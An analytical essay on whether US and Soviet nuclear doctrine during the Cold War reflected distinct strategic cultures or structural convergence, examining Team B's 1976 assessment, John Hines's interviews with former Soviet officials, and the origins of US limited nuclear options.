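# Strategic culture and structural convergence in US and Soviet nuclear doctrine

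## The two explanations and what each predicts

For more than four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear war with each other. Each government had to decide which targets its weapons would hit, when to fire them, whether to try to protect its own cities, and what to tell the other side about its plans. American officials also had to judge how Soviet officials were making these decisions, and from the 1970s American analysts disagreed about how to do that. Some thought the Soviet leadership had its own lasting understanding of nuclear war, rooted in Russian history and Soviet institutions. Others thought the weapons and the rivalry pushed both governments towards the same practices, whatever their pasts.

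The disagreement mattered for policy. If Soviet commanders did not share American ideas about restraint, an American war plan that relied on their restraint could get millions killed. If the two sides were becoming alike, American planners could learn a good deal about Soviet behaviour by examining their own. The question has returned because many proposals for managing advanced AI between the United States and China borrow from nuclear deterrence and assume some answer to this question.

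### How each explanation works

Strategic culture is the set of lasting beliefs, emotional responses and habits about the use of force that a state's strategists share. The political scientist Jack Snyder coined the term at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. His definition, one of 22 that Kuznar, Heath and Popp reviewed in *Strategic Culture* (2023), covers the "sum total of ideas, conditioned emotional responses, and patterns of habitual behavior" that strategists pick up from teaching or from one another. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), Snyder argued that American doctrines of limited nuclear war conflicted with deep-rooted Soviet beliefs.

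People and the organisations that train them pass on strategic culture. A war or a revolution leaves one generation with convictions about what works. That generation writes the manuals, teaches in the academies and picks its successors, so officers who never saw the original events still learn the lessons. Kuznar and colleagues give the example of academies that teach massed formations and attrition, whose graduates then use large formations in the next war out of habit. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist and early advocate of the idea, pointed out in *Strategic culture as context* (1999) that nearly all the policymakers and leading commanders of 1939 to 1941 had survived the First World War and had learned from it what modern war was.

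Structural convergence means that rivals become alike because they face the same technology, threats and competition. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) makes the best-known case for it. Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, a state that falls behind militarily risks defeat, much as a firm that falls behind its competitors risks bankruptcy. Governments therefore copy what seems to work for the most successful states. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, other powers set up general staffs on the Prussian model. Waltz thought the pressure affected even governments that set out to defy it, such as the Bolsheviks, who at first scorned conventional diplomacy but were practising it within five years.

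Nuclear technology also pushes the two countries toward similar forces. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between them, so leaders in Moscow and Washington face the same choice about whether to fire before the warheads land. Both countries can end up with early-warning radars, concrete silos and submarines that are hard to find without copying each other.

Waltz described a tendency, though, and did not say how long it would take. Competition does not always lead states to imitate each other, because a threatened state can also counter a rival's strength by different means, as when weaker navies have built submarines instead of battleships.

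### Nuclear terms

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Strategic weapons are those that can reach the other side's homeland, namely intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), missiles on submarines, and long-range bombers. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield. A launcher is a silo, a submarine tube, or an aircraft. One launcher may carry several warheads, so the side with more launchers may have fewer warheads. The two sides are at parity when their strategic forces are roughly equal.

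Two states live in mutual vulnerability when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. A government can accept that condition. It can also prepare for war-fighting, which means using nuclear weapons for military advantage if deterrence fails. War-fighting usually involves counterforce, which means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces. Counterforce, defences and shelters are all means of damage limitation, the effort to reduce harm to one's own country. Limited nuclear options are plans to use a few weapons on selected targets while holding the rest back.

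Several terms concern timing. First use means being the first to use any nuclear weapon in a war, even one that began with conventional arms. Pre-emption means striking because one believes the enemy is about to launch. Launch on warning, which Soviet officers called a retaliatory-meeting strike, means firing after radars or satellites have detected an enemy launch but before the warheads arrive. If a NATO commander fired a nuclear shell at tanks advancing in a conventional war, that would be first use but not pre-emption.

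Declaratory policy is what a state says it would do with its weapons, and its war plans may differ. In Moscow, the General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body, drew up those plans.

### The two arsenals from 1945 to 1991

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945 and soon afterwards dropped two on Japan. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. According to Vaynman and Williams (2005), both countries had developed thermonuclear bombs by 1953. These were roughly a thousand times more powerful than the earlier kind.

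In the early years, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The figures below come from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The last column gives the year the United States first had at least as many weapons as the Soviet Union had in the year on the left.

| Year | US weapons | Soviet weapons | US weapons per Soviet weapon | US reached the Soviet figure in |
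|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 | 1945 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 | 1949 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 | 1954 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 | 1957 |

The American figures that Washington declassified in 2010 are somewhat lower (18,638 in 1960) but don't change the overall pattern. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, which disagree with one another. Still, the lag of five to eight years in the table is consistent with the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), which puts the American numerical lead during the build-up at 6 to 10 years.

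The Soviet Union reached parity with the United States at about the start of the 1970s. It overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970, and the first agreement to limit strategic missiles followed in 1972. Parity came later by other measures. The total Soviet stockpile passed the American one in the late 1970s, but the United States, which had been first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, kept a lead in strategic warheads well into the 1980s. The Soviet stockpile peaked at around 40,000 weapons in the mid-1980s. Treaties in 1987 and 1991 then committed both sides to cuts. When the Soviet Union broke up, it had 10,271 strategic warheads and the United States had 10,563, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

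In 1960 Moscow had one nuclear weapon for every thirteen American ones. By 1972 it had a strategic force that Washington treated as equal to its own. If circumstances drive doctrine, Soviet doctrine should have changed over those years.

### Does behaviour count as culture?

Weighing culture against circumstances requires first saying what would count as evidence of culture. Scholars have disagreed about this since the 1990s.

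Gray defines strategic culture as the ideas, habits of mind and preferred methods that a community hands down, together with the behaviour that expresses them. He includes behaviour because strategists cannot act outside their upbringing. Anyone who separates culture from behaviour to measure the effect of one on the other makes the same mistake as a doctor who treats body and mind as separable. Gray's best example is Britain in the First World War, when a country with a maritime strategic culture sent a huge army to the Continent. On Gray's account, culture explains why the task felt so foreign and why so many Britons resolved afterwards never to repeat it, but not why Britain sent the army.

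Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studied the strategy of Ming China, objected that this explains nothing. If an analyst infers a warlike culture from warlike conduct and then uses the culture to explain the conduct, the argument is circular and no evidence could refute it. Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, still lists circularity among the faults of the first writers on the subject, along with a tendency to stereotype.

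Johnston's remedy is to confine culture to ideas and to look for it outside the decision it might explain. He asks how frequent a community of strategists believes conflict is, how well they think violence works, and whether they see disputes as zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. The evidence lies in their metaphors, their historical analogies, and the claims about cause and effect that everybody repeats or that nobody makes. Strategists who think conflict is constant, violence is effective and disputes are zero-sum should rank force high among their options. The analyst can then check whether the state acted on that ranking, and whether another factor, such as its relative strength, explains the action just as well.

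Gray admitted that he and others had at times been "perilously tautological", and that it might be better to reserve "culture" for ideas and preferences and call conduct "style". But he did not change his view of what the concept is for. He argued that policymakers want to know what an opponent's behaviour means, and that scholars can help them more by interpreting it than by trying to predict it.

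In his reply to Gray, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston stressed how much they agreed on, including that strategic cultures do not merely reflect the distribution of material power. He also objected, as Poore (2003) describes in *What is the context?*, that Gray had allowed geography and other outside pressures to override cultural preference. If strategists can act against their cultural preferences, something besides culture must help explain their conduct, and only a test can show how much each contributes. Poore sides with Gray but sees the same inconsistency. He would remove it by arguing that even geography and weapons have meaning for strategists only through their culture, which leaves nothing outside culture. He accepts that this makes the theory a tautology. Such a theory may be a good way to read Soviet documents, but it cannot show whether American planners in the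 same position would have acted differently.

Gray later dismissed the quarrel as a "burning issue for theory builders" that matters little to anyone else, in a 2006 text that appears in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026). He may be right about people who only want a general sense of an opponent. But the issue is decisive for choosing between two explanations of the same conduct, and Johnston has the stronger argument.

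The definition can still include some habits. Kuznar and colleagues include the practices that a community repeats and passes on, but exclude the rest of its strategic behaviour, which they treat as something to explain. Under that rule, the curriculum of a Soviet staff college can be evidence of culture, but the missile deployment that may have followed from it cannot.

### What culture would have to add

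Michael Desch's 1998 article "Culture Clash" proposed a further test for cultural explanations. Desch was sympathetic to realism, the school of thought, shared by Waltz and others, that explains what states do by power and insecurity. He argued that cultural explanations should be tested on cases where they and structural explanations predict different things, because both often fit the same facts. He concluded that cultural theories can supplement realism but cannot replace it. They may explain why a state is slow to adjust to its circumstances, why it sometimes fails to adjust and suffers for it, and what it does when those circumstances leave several options open.

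Gray thought the contrast between cultural and realist explanations was false because realists have cultures too. They do, but that doesn't answer Desch's question of whether people with a different culture would have acted differently. Desch thought the Cold War writers on strategic culture had made clear, testable predictions, but he still judged their work "largely discredited." Johnston, by contrast, complained that nobody could test it.

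Gray at first assumed that a strategic culture was a successful adaptation to a country's situation, since unsuccessful ones would have died out. In that case, culture and structure would predict much the same conduct in the long run. By 1999 he thought that cultures could be partly self-destructive, and that Russia's had contributed to the state's repeated collapses in the twentieth century. When a state keeps a harmful habit that it could drop, that is among the strongest evidence for the cultural explanation.

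### Differences without culture, and likeness without pressure

Many differences between the two sides need no cultural explanation, and geography accounts for some of them. The Soviet Union faced its likely enemies across land and had poor access to the open sea, while the United States had an ocean on either side. As one would expect, Moscow put more of its warheads on land-based missiles and Washington put more on submarines.

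Others come from technical lag. The National Academy of Sciences noted that the total explosive power of the Soviet arsenal stayed considerably above the American total in the later Cold War, while the average yield of an American weapon fell from a peak above one megaton to just above 200 kilotons. One could read a Russian taste for mass into this. Accuracy offers a duller explanation. The ability of a warhead to destroy a hard target such as a silo varies roughly as

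$$\frac{Y^{2/3}}{\mathrm{CEP}^2},$$

where $Y$ is the yield and CEP, the usual measure of accuracy, is the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving the CEP does as much good as multiplying the yield by eight. A country with poorer guidance therefore needs much bigger warheads for the same job, whatever its officers believe.

Relative weakness also matters, because a side that expects to lose most of its weapons to a first strike has a strong reason to fire early. That reason weakens as its forces become larger and harder to destroy. Because the Soviet Union built its arsenal years after the United States, comparing the two in any one year may mean comparing different stages of the same development.

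Similarity is also weak evidence of convergence, because two countries with similar strategic cultures would act alike without any pressure to converge. Johnston warns of "maximum difference imaging", the tendency to see a rival as one's own opposite, and adds that another country's dominant strategic culture may resemble one's own. His research on Ming China shows how hard it can be to tell the two explanations apart. The working strategic culture he found there, which he labelled *parabellum* after the Latin saying about preparing for war, treated conflict as constant and favoured force when the state was strong, roughly as a realist would expect of any state.

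### Domestic politics

A third explanation concerns who gained from decisions within each state. Armed services want missions and budgets, and arms manufacturers want orders. Leaders need the support of both, and an election or a succession can change who decides. The Soviet arms industry was powerful enough to make this explanation a serious possibility for the Soviet Union as well as the United States. On this view, a weapon may exist because an organisation wanted to build it, and strategists found a use for it afterwards.

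Domestic politics is easy to confuse with culture because both are internal to the state, but the speed of change helps to tell them apart. Gray cites the middle and late 1980s as evidence for the power of ideas, because Soviet ideology and foreign policy changed radically although American military strength had not. This is good evidence against any account based on the military balance alone. But Gray also says that something that can be reshaped within a decade hardly deserves to be called culture, and by that standard the Soviet change looks more like the work of a new leadership.

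### Three questions for every case

Three questions can separate the explanations, and each leads to different expectations.

| Question | Strategic culture | Structural convergence | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sides differ when their circumstances are alike? | Yes, along lines already visible in their training and history | Little, once any lag has passed | Yes, where their institutions and coalitions differ |
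| Does a side change when its circumstances change, and how fast? | Slowly, over a generation or more | In the time it takes to build weapons and rewrite plans | On the timetable of budgets, elections and successions |
| Do words, war plans, forces and negotiating positions move together? | Mostly, since the same beliefs lie behind them all | Plans and forces do; words may trail | Often not, since different organisations control them |

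The first question is easiest to put to the years after 1970, when the forces were roughly equal, though geography never became equal.

Using the pace of change to test the two explanations requires time limits, because without them any result would fit either one. Snyder allowed that even deep-rooted beliefs may change slowly as technology does. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine objects to calling culture "semipermanent", on the ground that a thing is either temporary or permanent. This is too strict, since many things change slowly, but anyone who argues that culture does so has to specify how slowly. Gray's remark about decades suggests a rough threshold. A Soviet practice that shifted within ten years of a change in circumstances is evidence against the cultural explanation, while one that outlasted a generation of officers after its original reason had gone is evidence for it. The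 convergence explanation also needs a limit, because its supporters can otherwise excuse any difference as a lag. The American lead of 6 to 10 years is a fair allowance, so a difference that lasted twenty years under similar conditions was probably not a lag.

For the third question, some kinds of record deserve more trust than others. Declaratory policy is easy to announce and is meant for an audience, and one school of writers on strategic culture in the 1980s treated the language of strategy mainly as a way to justify force in public. War plans were secret, so they are better evidence of what officers meant to do. Forces show what a state spent money on, though it may have bought them to keep a factory busy. Negotiating positions show what a government was willing to give up. Where a government renounced something in public but its staff kept rehearsing it, the rehearsals are better evidence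 than the renunciation.

None of these records shows how either side would have behaved in a nuclear war. Gray, who takes the cultural view, holds that grim circumstances leave less room for cultural preference, but also that people who must decide in a hurry fall back on "cultural instinct". In a nuclear crisis, with half an hour to decide, these claims could support opposite predictions about how much culture would matter.

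## Whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war

In 1976 American intelligence agencies could count Soviet missile silos, but they knew much less about what Soviet leaders expected to achieve with the missiles. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, but some analysts thought Soviet leaders believed they could win one. The two sides' forces were by then roughly equal, so a lasting difference in these beliefs would be strong evidence for the cultural explanation.

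The dispute sharpened that year, when George H. W. Bush, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave a panel of outsiders twelve weeks to examine the agencies' secret data and write a rival assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, which was called Team B. In its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked analysts with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies had. The Senate Intelligence Committee later complained that Team B represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the new one.

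### Team B's case

Team B thought the agencies relied too heavily on satellites and listening devices, which reveal what weapons a country has but not why it wants them. The agencies therefore had to make assumptions about Soviet purposes, and in Team B's view they assumed that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place, an error the panel called "mirror-imaging".

Team B traced the error to American history. America's commercial society treated war as an aberration, and nobody had been able to threaten US territory with strategic attack until the first Soviet ICBMs. The Soviet Union had the longest frontier in the world and a long history of invading its neighbours and being invaded. Team B argued that the prospect of terrible losses at home was therefore nothing new to the Soviet Union, and that nuclear weapons gave it no reason to abandon traditional military thinking.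 In the panel's view, Soviet leaders followed Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as an extension of politics, and regarded nuclear forces as one means of coercion among many. This was in effect a theory of strategic culture, although Snyder did not publish the term until a year later.

Team B's main claim about intentions was that Soviet leaders had disagreed at times in the 1960s but now apparently thought a nuclear war "could be fought and won". Elsewhere in the report, it wrote more cautiously of "the possibility" that the Russians seriously believed this. It cited Soviet military doctrine, which called for the ability to win, and the scale of Soviet spending on missiles, hardened command posts and civil defence. None of this was direct evidence of what Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, or his colleagues thought. Because the panel rarely compared Soviet forces with American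 ones, it also could not show that a government with different beliefs would have built anything different.

Pipes made the argument publicly in July 1977 in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", an article in the magazine Commentary. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes him as saying that, in the Soviet view, a country with better preparations and a superior strategy "could win and emerge a viable society". He held to this position into the 1980s. When a State Department adviser suggested in Commentary that fear was likelier than greed to make Moscow use nuclear weapons first, Pipes answered that Soviet doctrine had treated nuclear weapons as the decisive instruments of modern war since the late 1950s. He also asked for evidence that Soviet leaders took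 nuclear winter seriously.

### The agencies disagree among themselves

The agencies' own position was closer to Team B's than the quarrel suggests. They completed their main estimate of Soviet strategic forces in the same month, December 1976. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) reports that they wrote that Soviet leaders agreed on the need to ensure their country's survival in a nuclear war, and that Soviet doctrine held that such a war could be won. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force went further, and thought Soviet leaders saw a real prospect of being able to fight a nuclear war and keep enough resources to dominate the world afterward.

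The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented, refusing to describe Soviet aims as a "war-winning" or even a "war-survival" posture. Its director argued that Moscow was improving its forces mainly to avoid falling behind the United States. By that account, competition alone could explain the behavior that Team B attributed to a distinctive Soviet view of war.

The agencies soon returned to the question in a broader estimate. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, Bush told the estimate's readers that there was "very little hard evidence" about Soviet objectives for strategic forces. The agencies agreed that Soviet doctrine called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war, and that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid one because it would put everything they had achieved at risk. They disagreed about whether those leaders considered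 a war-winning capability a realistic goal, and the estimate gives both arguments without attributing either to particular agencies.

By early 1977, American analysts largely agreed on what Soviet doctrine called for but disagreed about whether anyone in power believed it. The Carter administration, which took office that January, at first rejected Team B's conclusion that Moscow had a war-fighting strategy. A Team B member later told WGBH that a group appointed by Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, came to much the same view within a couple of years. Preparing to fight a nuclear war did not necessarily mean that Soviet leaders expected to win one, however. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Hines in 1991 that he had concluded that Soviet civilian leaders did not think they could win. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, had been unsure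 whether they believed their own "pep talk".

### Why the same writings supported opposite readings

Both sides drew on Soviet military books and journals, many available in translation. *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine* (Lambeth, 1978) described the two extremes. Some analysts took the writings literally. They argued that Soviet officers said they intended to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, that Soviet weapons programmes were consistent with this, and that it was prudent for the United States to plan accordingly. Others replied that professional soldiers wrote the texts, while civilians in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, made the decisions. They regarded the doctrine as a wish-list that the armed services used in budget fights, and thought the leadership's caution in crises was better evidence of its beliefs.

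Much of the confusion came from Soviet officers' statements that if the imperialists started a nuclear war, the Soviet Union would have to fight it and could win it. These statements could be a forecast or what an army has to tell soldiers who would otherwise see no point in training. Ermarth (1978), in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, reported that defenders of Soviet orthodoxy made the second argument themselves, warning that if people stopped believing a nuclear disaster was manageable, pacifism and defeatism would follow and the military effort would slacken.

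In Lambeth's account, Soviet planners thought the best deterrent was the ability to fight, because it did not depend on the enemy's good will. An officer who wanted only to deter an attack would therefore ask for much the same forces as one who expected to win, so observers could not tell from the weapons which view Soviet leaders held. Lambeth leaned towards taking Soviet doctrinal texts seriously, but only as a guide to how Soviet leaders thought about deterrence and about their duties if it failed. He warned that anyone who read them as a master plan of Soviet goals could go dangerously wrong.

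The terms used for Soviet doctrine also misled people. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the research institute of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines that Soviet military experts did not call their own doctrine "deterrence". They reserved a phrase meaning "deterrence through terror" for the American doctrine, and described their own by saying they would "not allow" the United States to think it could strike without suffering a devastating reply. Soviet diplomats, however, did call Soviet policy "deterrence". Americans could therefore get a different impression from the military press, which showed officers preparing for war, than from negotiating with the diplomats.

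Raymond Garthoff negotiated with the Soviets in the strategic arms talks of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and later became one of the first Western analysts to obtain a nearly complete run of the restricted General Staff journal *Military Thought*. In Hines's summary, Garthoff held that Soviet political and military leaders saw mutual deterrence as basically stable and as the best way to avoid nuclear war, and that the political leadership had given up the aim of superiority. He did not deny that Soviet forces would fight if war came, or that they would try to leave their own country less devastated than the United States.

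His critics could object that Soviet diplomats were telling Americans what they wanted to hear. A commentator for the Hoover Institution argues that from the late 1960s Moscow worked hard to convince Americans that it shared their ideas, while Soviet officers wrote what they thought in mostly classified professional literature. The objection has some force, but it depends on officers being candid when they write for other officers. In a one-party state, officers writing in classified journals also had readers they needed to satisfy.

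Ermarth, who had directed RAND's strategic studies programme, came closest to separating Soviet doctrine from what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war. He criticised Americans for assuming that Soviet strategic thinking had to resemble their own or would in time. But he also wrote that both countries' elites had agreed for a generation that an all-out nuclear war would be a disaster. He suspected that the death and suffering it would cause were more real to Russians than to Americans, because Russians had been through so much war. Team B had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from Russia's history of war.

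In Ermarth's account, the Soviet system decided that it "had to believe in survival and victory of some form". The party based its right to rule on its claim to understand the laws of history, which led to the triumph of socialism, so it could hardly admit that a doomed opponent could stop history with the right weapon. Ermarth did not think this belief absurd, since no government facing a powerful and hostile United States could give up on its own defense and survival. He also thought this article of faith was becoming more plausible militarily as Soviet forces grew.

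A government can need to maintain a belief that its leaders do not hold. Finding out whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war therefore required asking people who had worked for them.

### The Hines interviews

John Hines had commanded a US Army company in Germany and later spent about nine years in and around the government offices that analysed Soviet forces. He came away frustrated with colleagues who were certain about ambiguous evidence. From 1990 until the end of 1994, he interviewed former Soviet officials in Moscow. His 1995 doctoral thesis contains records of interviews with 22 former Soviet officers, officials and analysts, and with seven Americans. The Pentagon contractor BDM produced a parallel version the same year.

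Several of his subjects had been close to the decisions. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev was Chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988. General Andrian Danilevich had spent 26 years on the General Staff and advised its chiefs on doctrine. Vitalii Tsygichko had run computer models of nuclear and conventional war for military intelligence. Iurii Mozzhorin had directed the missile industry's leading research institute for thirty years. Others had been aides to Dmitrii Ustinov, who ran the arms industry for the party and then became defence minister.

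Hines chose people from rival organisations, interviewed them separately, and asked them all the same questions where he could. He did not tell one what another had said unless he needed to provoke an answer. He interviewed most of them repeatedly over months or years. He also compared their accounts with *Military Thought* and with lectures from the General Staff's academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied, largely word for word, while studying there between 1973 and 1975. Pipes and Ermarth commented on drafts.

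These checks help, but they do not make up for missing documents. Hines tried repeatedly to get into the defence ministry and party archives, where almost everything after 1963 stayed closed. He acknowledged that memory is selective and often self-serving. He also treated his own surprise at some answers as a kind of confirmation, which is weak evidence because invented answers can also be surprising.

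The interviewees had just seen their country lose the Cold War and then disappear. They had reason to present themselves as sober professionals, and to blame the arms industry or Andrei Grechko, the defence minister from 1967 until his death in 1976. But they also admitted that the Soviet Union had sought nuclear superiority, that the military had preferred to strike first if an attack looked imminent, and that their superiors had suppressed unwelcome research. They would probably have left out these admissions if they had been inventing a peaceful past.

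A more serious problem is that some of the evidence comes from very few people. Danilevich and Tsygichko account for 13 of the 40 Soviet interview records, and each of the best-known stories about victory comes from a single witness. Burr and Savranskaya report that later oral histories support the finding that fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders, but Tsygichko also took part in one of those, a 2006 roundtable in Stockholm.

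### What the interviewees said about victory

Mozzhorin said that in June 1968 he presented his institute's modelling of a nuclear war to the defence ministry's scientific and technical council, at a meeting Grechko attended. The modelling showed that the Soviet Union could not win, whether it struck first or retaliated. The first-strike result matters most, because a government that expected to win would rely on striking first. Hines lists these conclusions among those that officials suppressed.

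Mozzhorin had a stake in the finding that a first strike could not bring victory, because it helped the case he had made in the 1960s for spending money on stronger silos instead of more missiles. The model also dates from 1968, before the Soviet Union had reached parity, so Pipes could reply that it described a weaker force than the one Brezhnev had in 1976.

Danilevich said he attended an exercise in 1972, when US and Soviet forces were roughly equal. Officers told Brezhnev, Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin and Grechko that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, about a third of the population, and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. They then gave Brezhnev a button and asked him to order retaliation. Brezhnev turned pale and began to sweat, and his hand shook. He asked Grechko several times, "this is definitely an exercise?"

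According to Danilevich, the political leaders took part in no other nuclear exercise before 1990, never again inquired seriously into nuclear strategy, and left the General Staff to make its plans alone. He said that when Politburo members discussed possible uses of nuclear weapons, they shied away from authorising any.

Brezhnev's reaction to the exercise matters because he would have given the order to launch. But the exercise began with an American attack, so his reaction shows his fear of nuclear war more clearly than his opinion of a Soviet first strike. The 1968 modelling covers a first strike but predates parity. Neither piece of evidence would refute Pipes on its own. Together they make it hard to believe that the leadership became confident of victory in the years between them and Team B's report, especially as Akhromeev, Tsygichko and Danilevich all described leaders or staff officers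 who understood how destructive a nuclear war would be, and Akhromeev told Hines that in practical terms neither side would win.

Officials also kept the results of the 1972 study from circulating, according to Danilevich. In later models, analysts lowered the predicted destruction by assuming that a certain share of American warheads would miss or fail to explode. Some warheads would have failed, but Danilevich said officials suppressed and altered these studies to protect morale.

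Tsygichko said the official line did not change because the Soviet Union had to maintain, for ideological reasons, the belief that it could win a nuclear war, but he called this a "theoretical" idea. The General Staff never developed a working definition of victory. Its planners calculated how much damage they could do to the enemy and hoped that some "pockets" of civilisation would survive at home. Ermarth had inferred something close to this in 1978 without access to any of these people.

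This evidence also suggests that Brezhnev meant what he said publicly about nuclear war. He several times called it "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Americans had good reason to discount this as propaganda, since he risked nothing by saying it and it appealed to Western opinion.

The answer to Pipes's question about nuclear winter is less complete. Burr and Savranskaya report Tsygichko's claim that Soviet military analysts had discussed such effects, though not by that name, years before American scientists published on them in the 1980s. This claim concerns only the analysts, but a story from Danilevich gives a hint about their superiors. He said that in the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against Washington, up to possible nuclear strikes, and that Castro dropped the subject after Moscow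 sent experts to explain what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment.

The evidence on survival is more mixed. Burr and Savranskaya write that nobody in the leadership believed the official claim that the country could survive a nuclear war, but the interviews do not quite support this. Danilevich told Hines that people accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s. Brezhnev's high command also spent heavily on shelters and stocks of food, which Tsygichko took as a sign that the leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war in some circumstances. Hines thought it more likely that they expected to have to ride out an attack, and that Politburo members vainly hoped to save their own lives and power.

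### What remains of Pipes's claim

Pipes described Soviet doctrine accurately but was probably wrong about what Soviet leaders believed. Team B said they had moved from doubt in the 1960s to confidence in victory. The interviews suggest that they became more afraid as their forces grew and their analysts told them more. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion because it consists of a few recollections, with no Politburo records to check them against.

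The evidence does support the claim that Soviet forces prepared to fight if deterrence failed. The academy lectures from 1973 to 1975 trained officers to wage a nuclear war, though they reflect little confidence in winning one. Team B was also right that Soviet planners saw deterrence and readiness to fight as complementary, as Hines acknowledges. An American commander would have been right to expect hard fighting after the first nuclear exchange, but wrong to expect Moscow to start a nuclear war because it thought it would win.

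In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted extracts from Team B's report and praised it for exposing mirror-imaging, which the institute thinks still distorts American assessments. The warning is sensible in general, but in 1976 it would have been more accurate to assume that Brezhnev feared nuclear war about as much as an American president did than to accept Team B's view.

The official belief in victory is harder to classify. It lasted from the Khrushchev years into the 1980s, long enough to count as a cultural habit, and it shaped what officers learned. In the early 1970s, some Soviet commanders still thought of nuclear weapons as super-artillery. But the strategists who had seen the calculations did not share the belief. They continued to profess it because the party's authority depended on it, so domestic politics explains its survival better than culture does.

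Soviet leaders dreaded a nuclear war but planned to win it, and the United States also planned to win. When asked about winning a nuclear war, Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, replied that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment, according to *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*.

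## Limited nuclear war and the Soviet response

A leader who fears all-out nuclear war has a strong reason to stop a small one before it grows. From 1974, the United States based part of its war planning on the hope that Soviet leaders would reason this way. Snyder warned in 1977 that they might not reason this way.

### Why Washington wanted smaller options

On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, President Richard Nixon went to the Pentagon for a briefing on the American nuclear war plan, the SIOP (Single Integrated Operational Plan), which gave him five options. Burr (2005), in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*, reports from declassified documents that in 1971 the narrowest pre-emptive option called for some 3,200 bombs and warheads against 1,700 installations. In 1973 the smallest option still used 2,500 warheads, according to the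 U.S. State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called this the "horror strategy". He later said it was "the height of immorality" for a president to have no option except killing 80 million people.

James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst who became defence secretary in 1973, worried that nobody would believe the threat of "assured destruction", which was to answer a nuclear attack by devastating Soviet society. In his annual report of March 1974, which appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006), he argued that the growth of the Soviet missile force had undercut this threat. If Moscow fired a few missiles at American bases and spared the cities, the president could either destroy Soviet cities and lose his own in return, or give in. Schlesinger wanted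 options "other than suicide or surrender". In the full text, which Air & Space Forces Magazine also published, he said that the Soviet Union now had the missiles for such selective attacks. He denied that the new American options included a disarming first strike, which he thought neither side could hope to carry out.

In May 1969, when Kissinger raised a scenario similar to Schlesinger's, a deputy director of the CIA told him that a limited Soviet attack was the "least likely contingency". But Schlesinger's argument did not depend on a limited attack on the United States, because it also applied to a war in Europe. NATO relied on American nuclear weapons there to make up for its weaker conventional forces, and Soviet leaders might doubt that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg.

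On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). It ordered planners to prepare a wide range of limited nuclear options, using both long-range and theatre weapons, that could end a war on acceptable terms at the lowest possible level of violence. In *Nuclear Policy*, the memorandum he sent Nixon with the draft, Kissinger explained that the options had to "control escalation by setting clear boundaries on the scale of the attack". He wanted the first set within three months. The directive kept the large options in case escalation could not be controlled, along with a reserve force to protect the country after a major war. The new purpose of the large options was to delay the Soviet Union's return as a major power by attacking its military, economic and political structures. Kissinger contrasted this with the "wholesale destruction" of forces, people and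 industry, but Burr points out that he never explained how planners could destroy the economic structures without destroying the people.

The options were slow to arrive. Schlesinger's detailed guidance of April 1974 discussed limited strikes only in general terms. When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, he and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, found that most of the new options were still massive, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). A White House memorandum to Carter that year, also published by the Archive, concluded that the United States had a doctrine for limited nuclear war but seemed to lack some of the defensive capabilities needed to make it practical.

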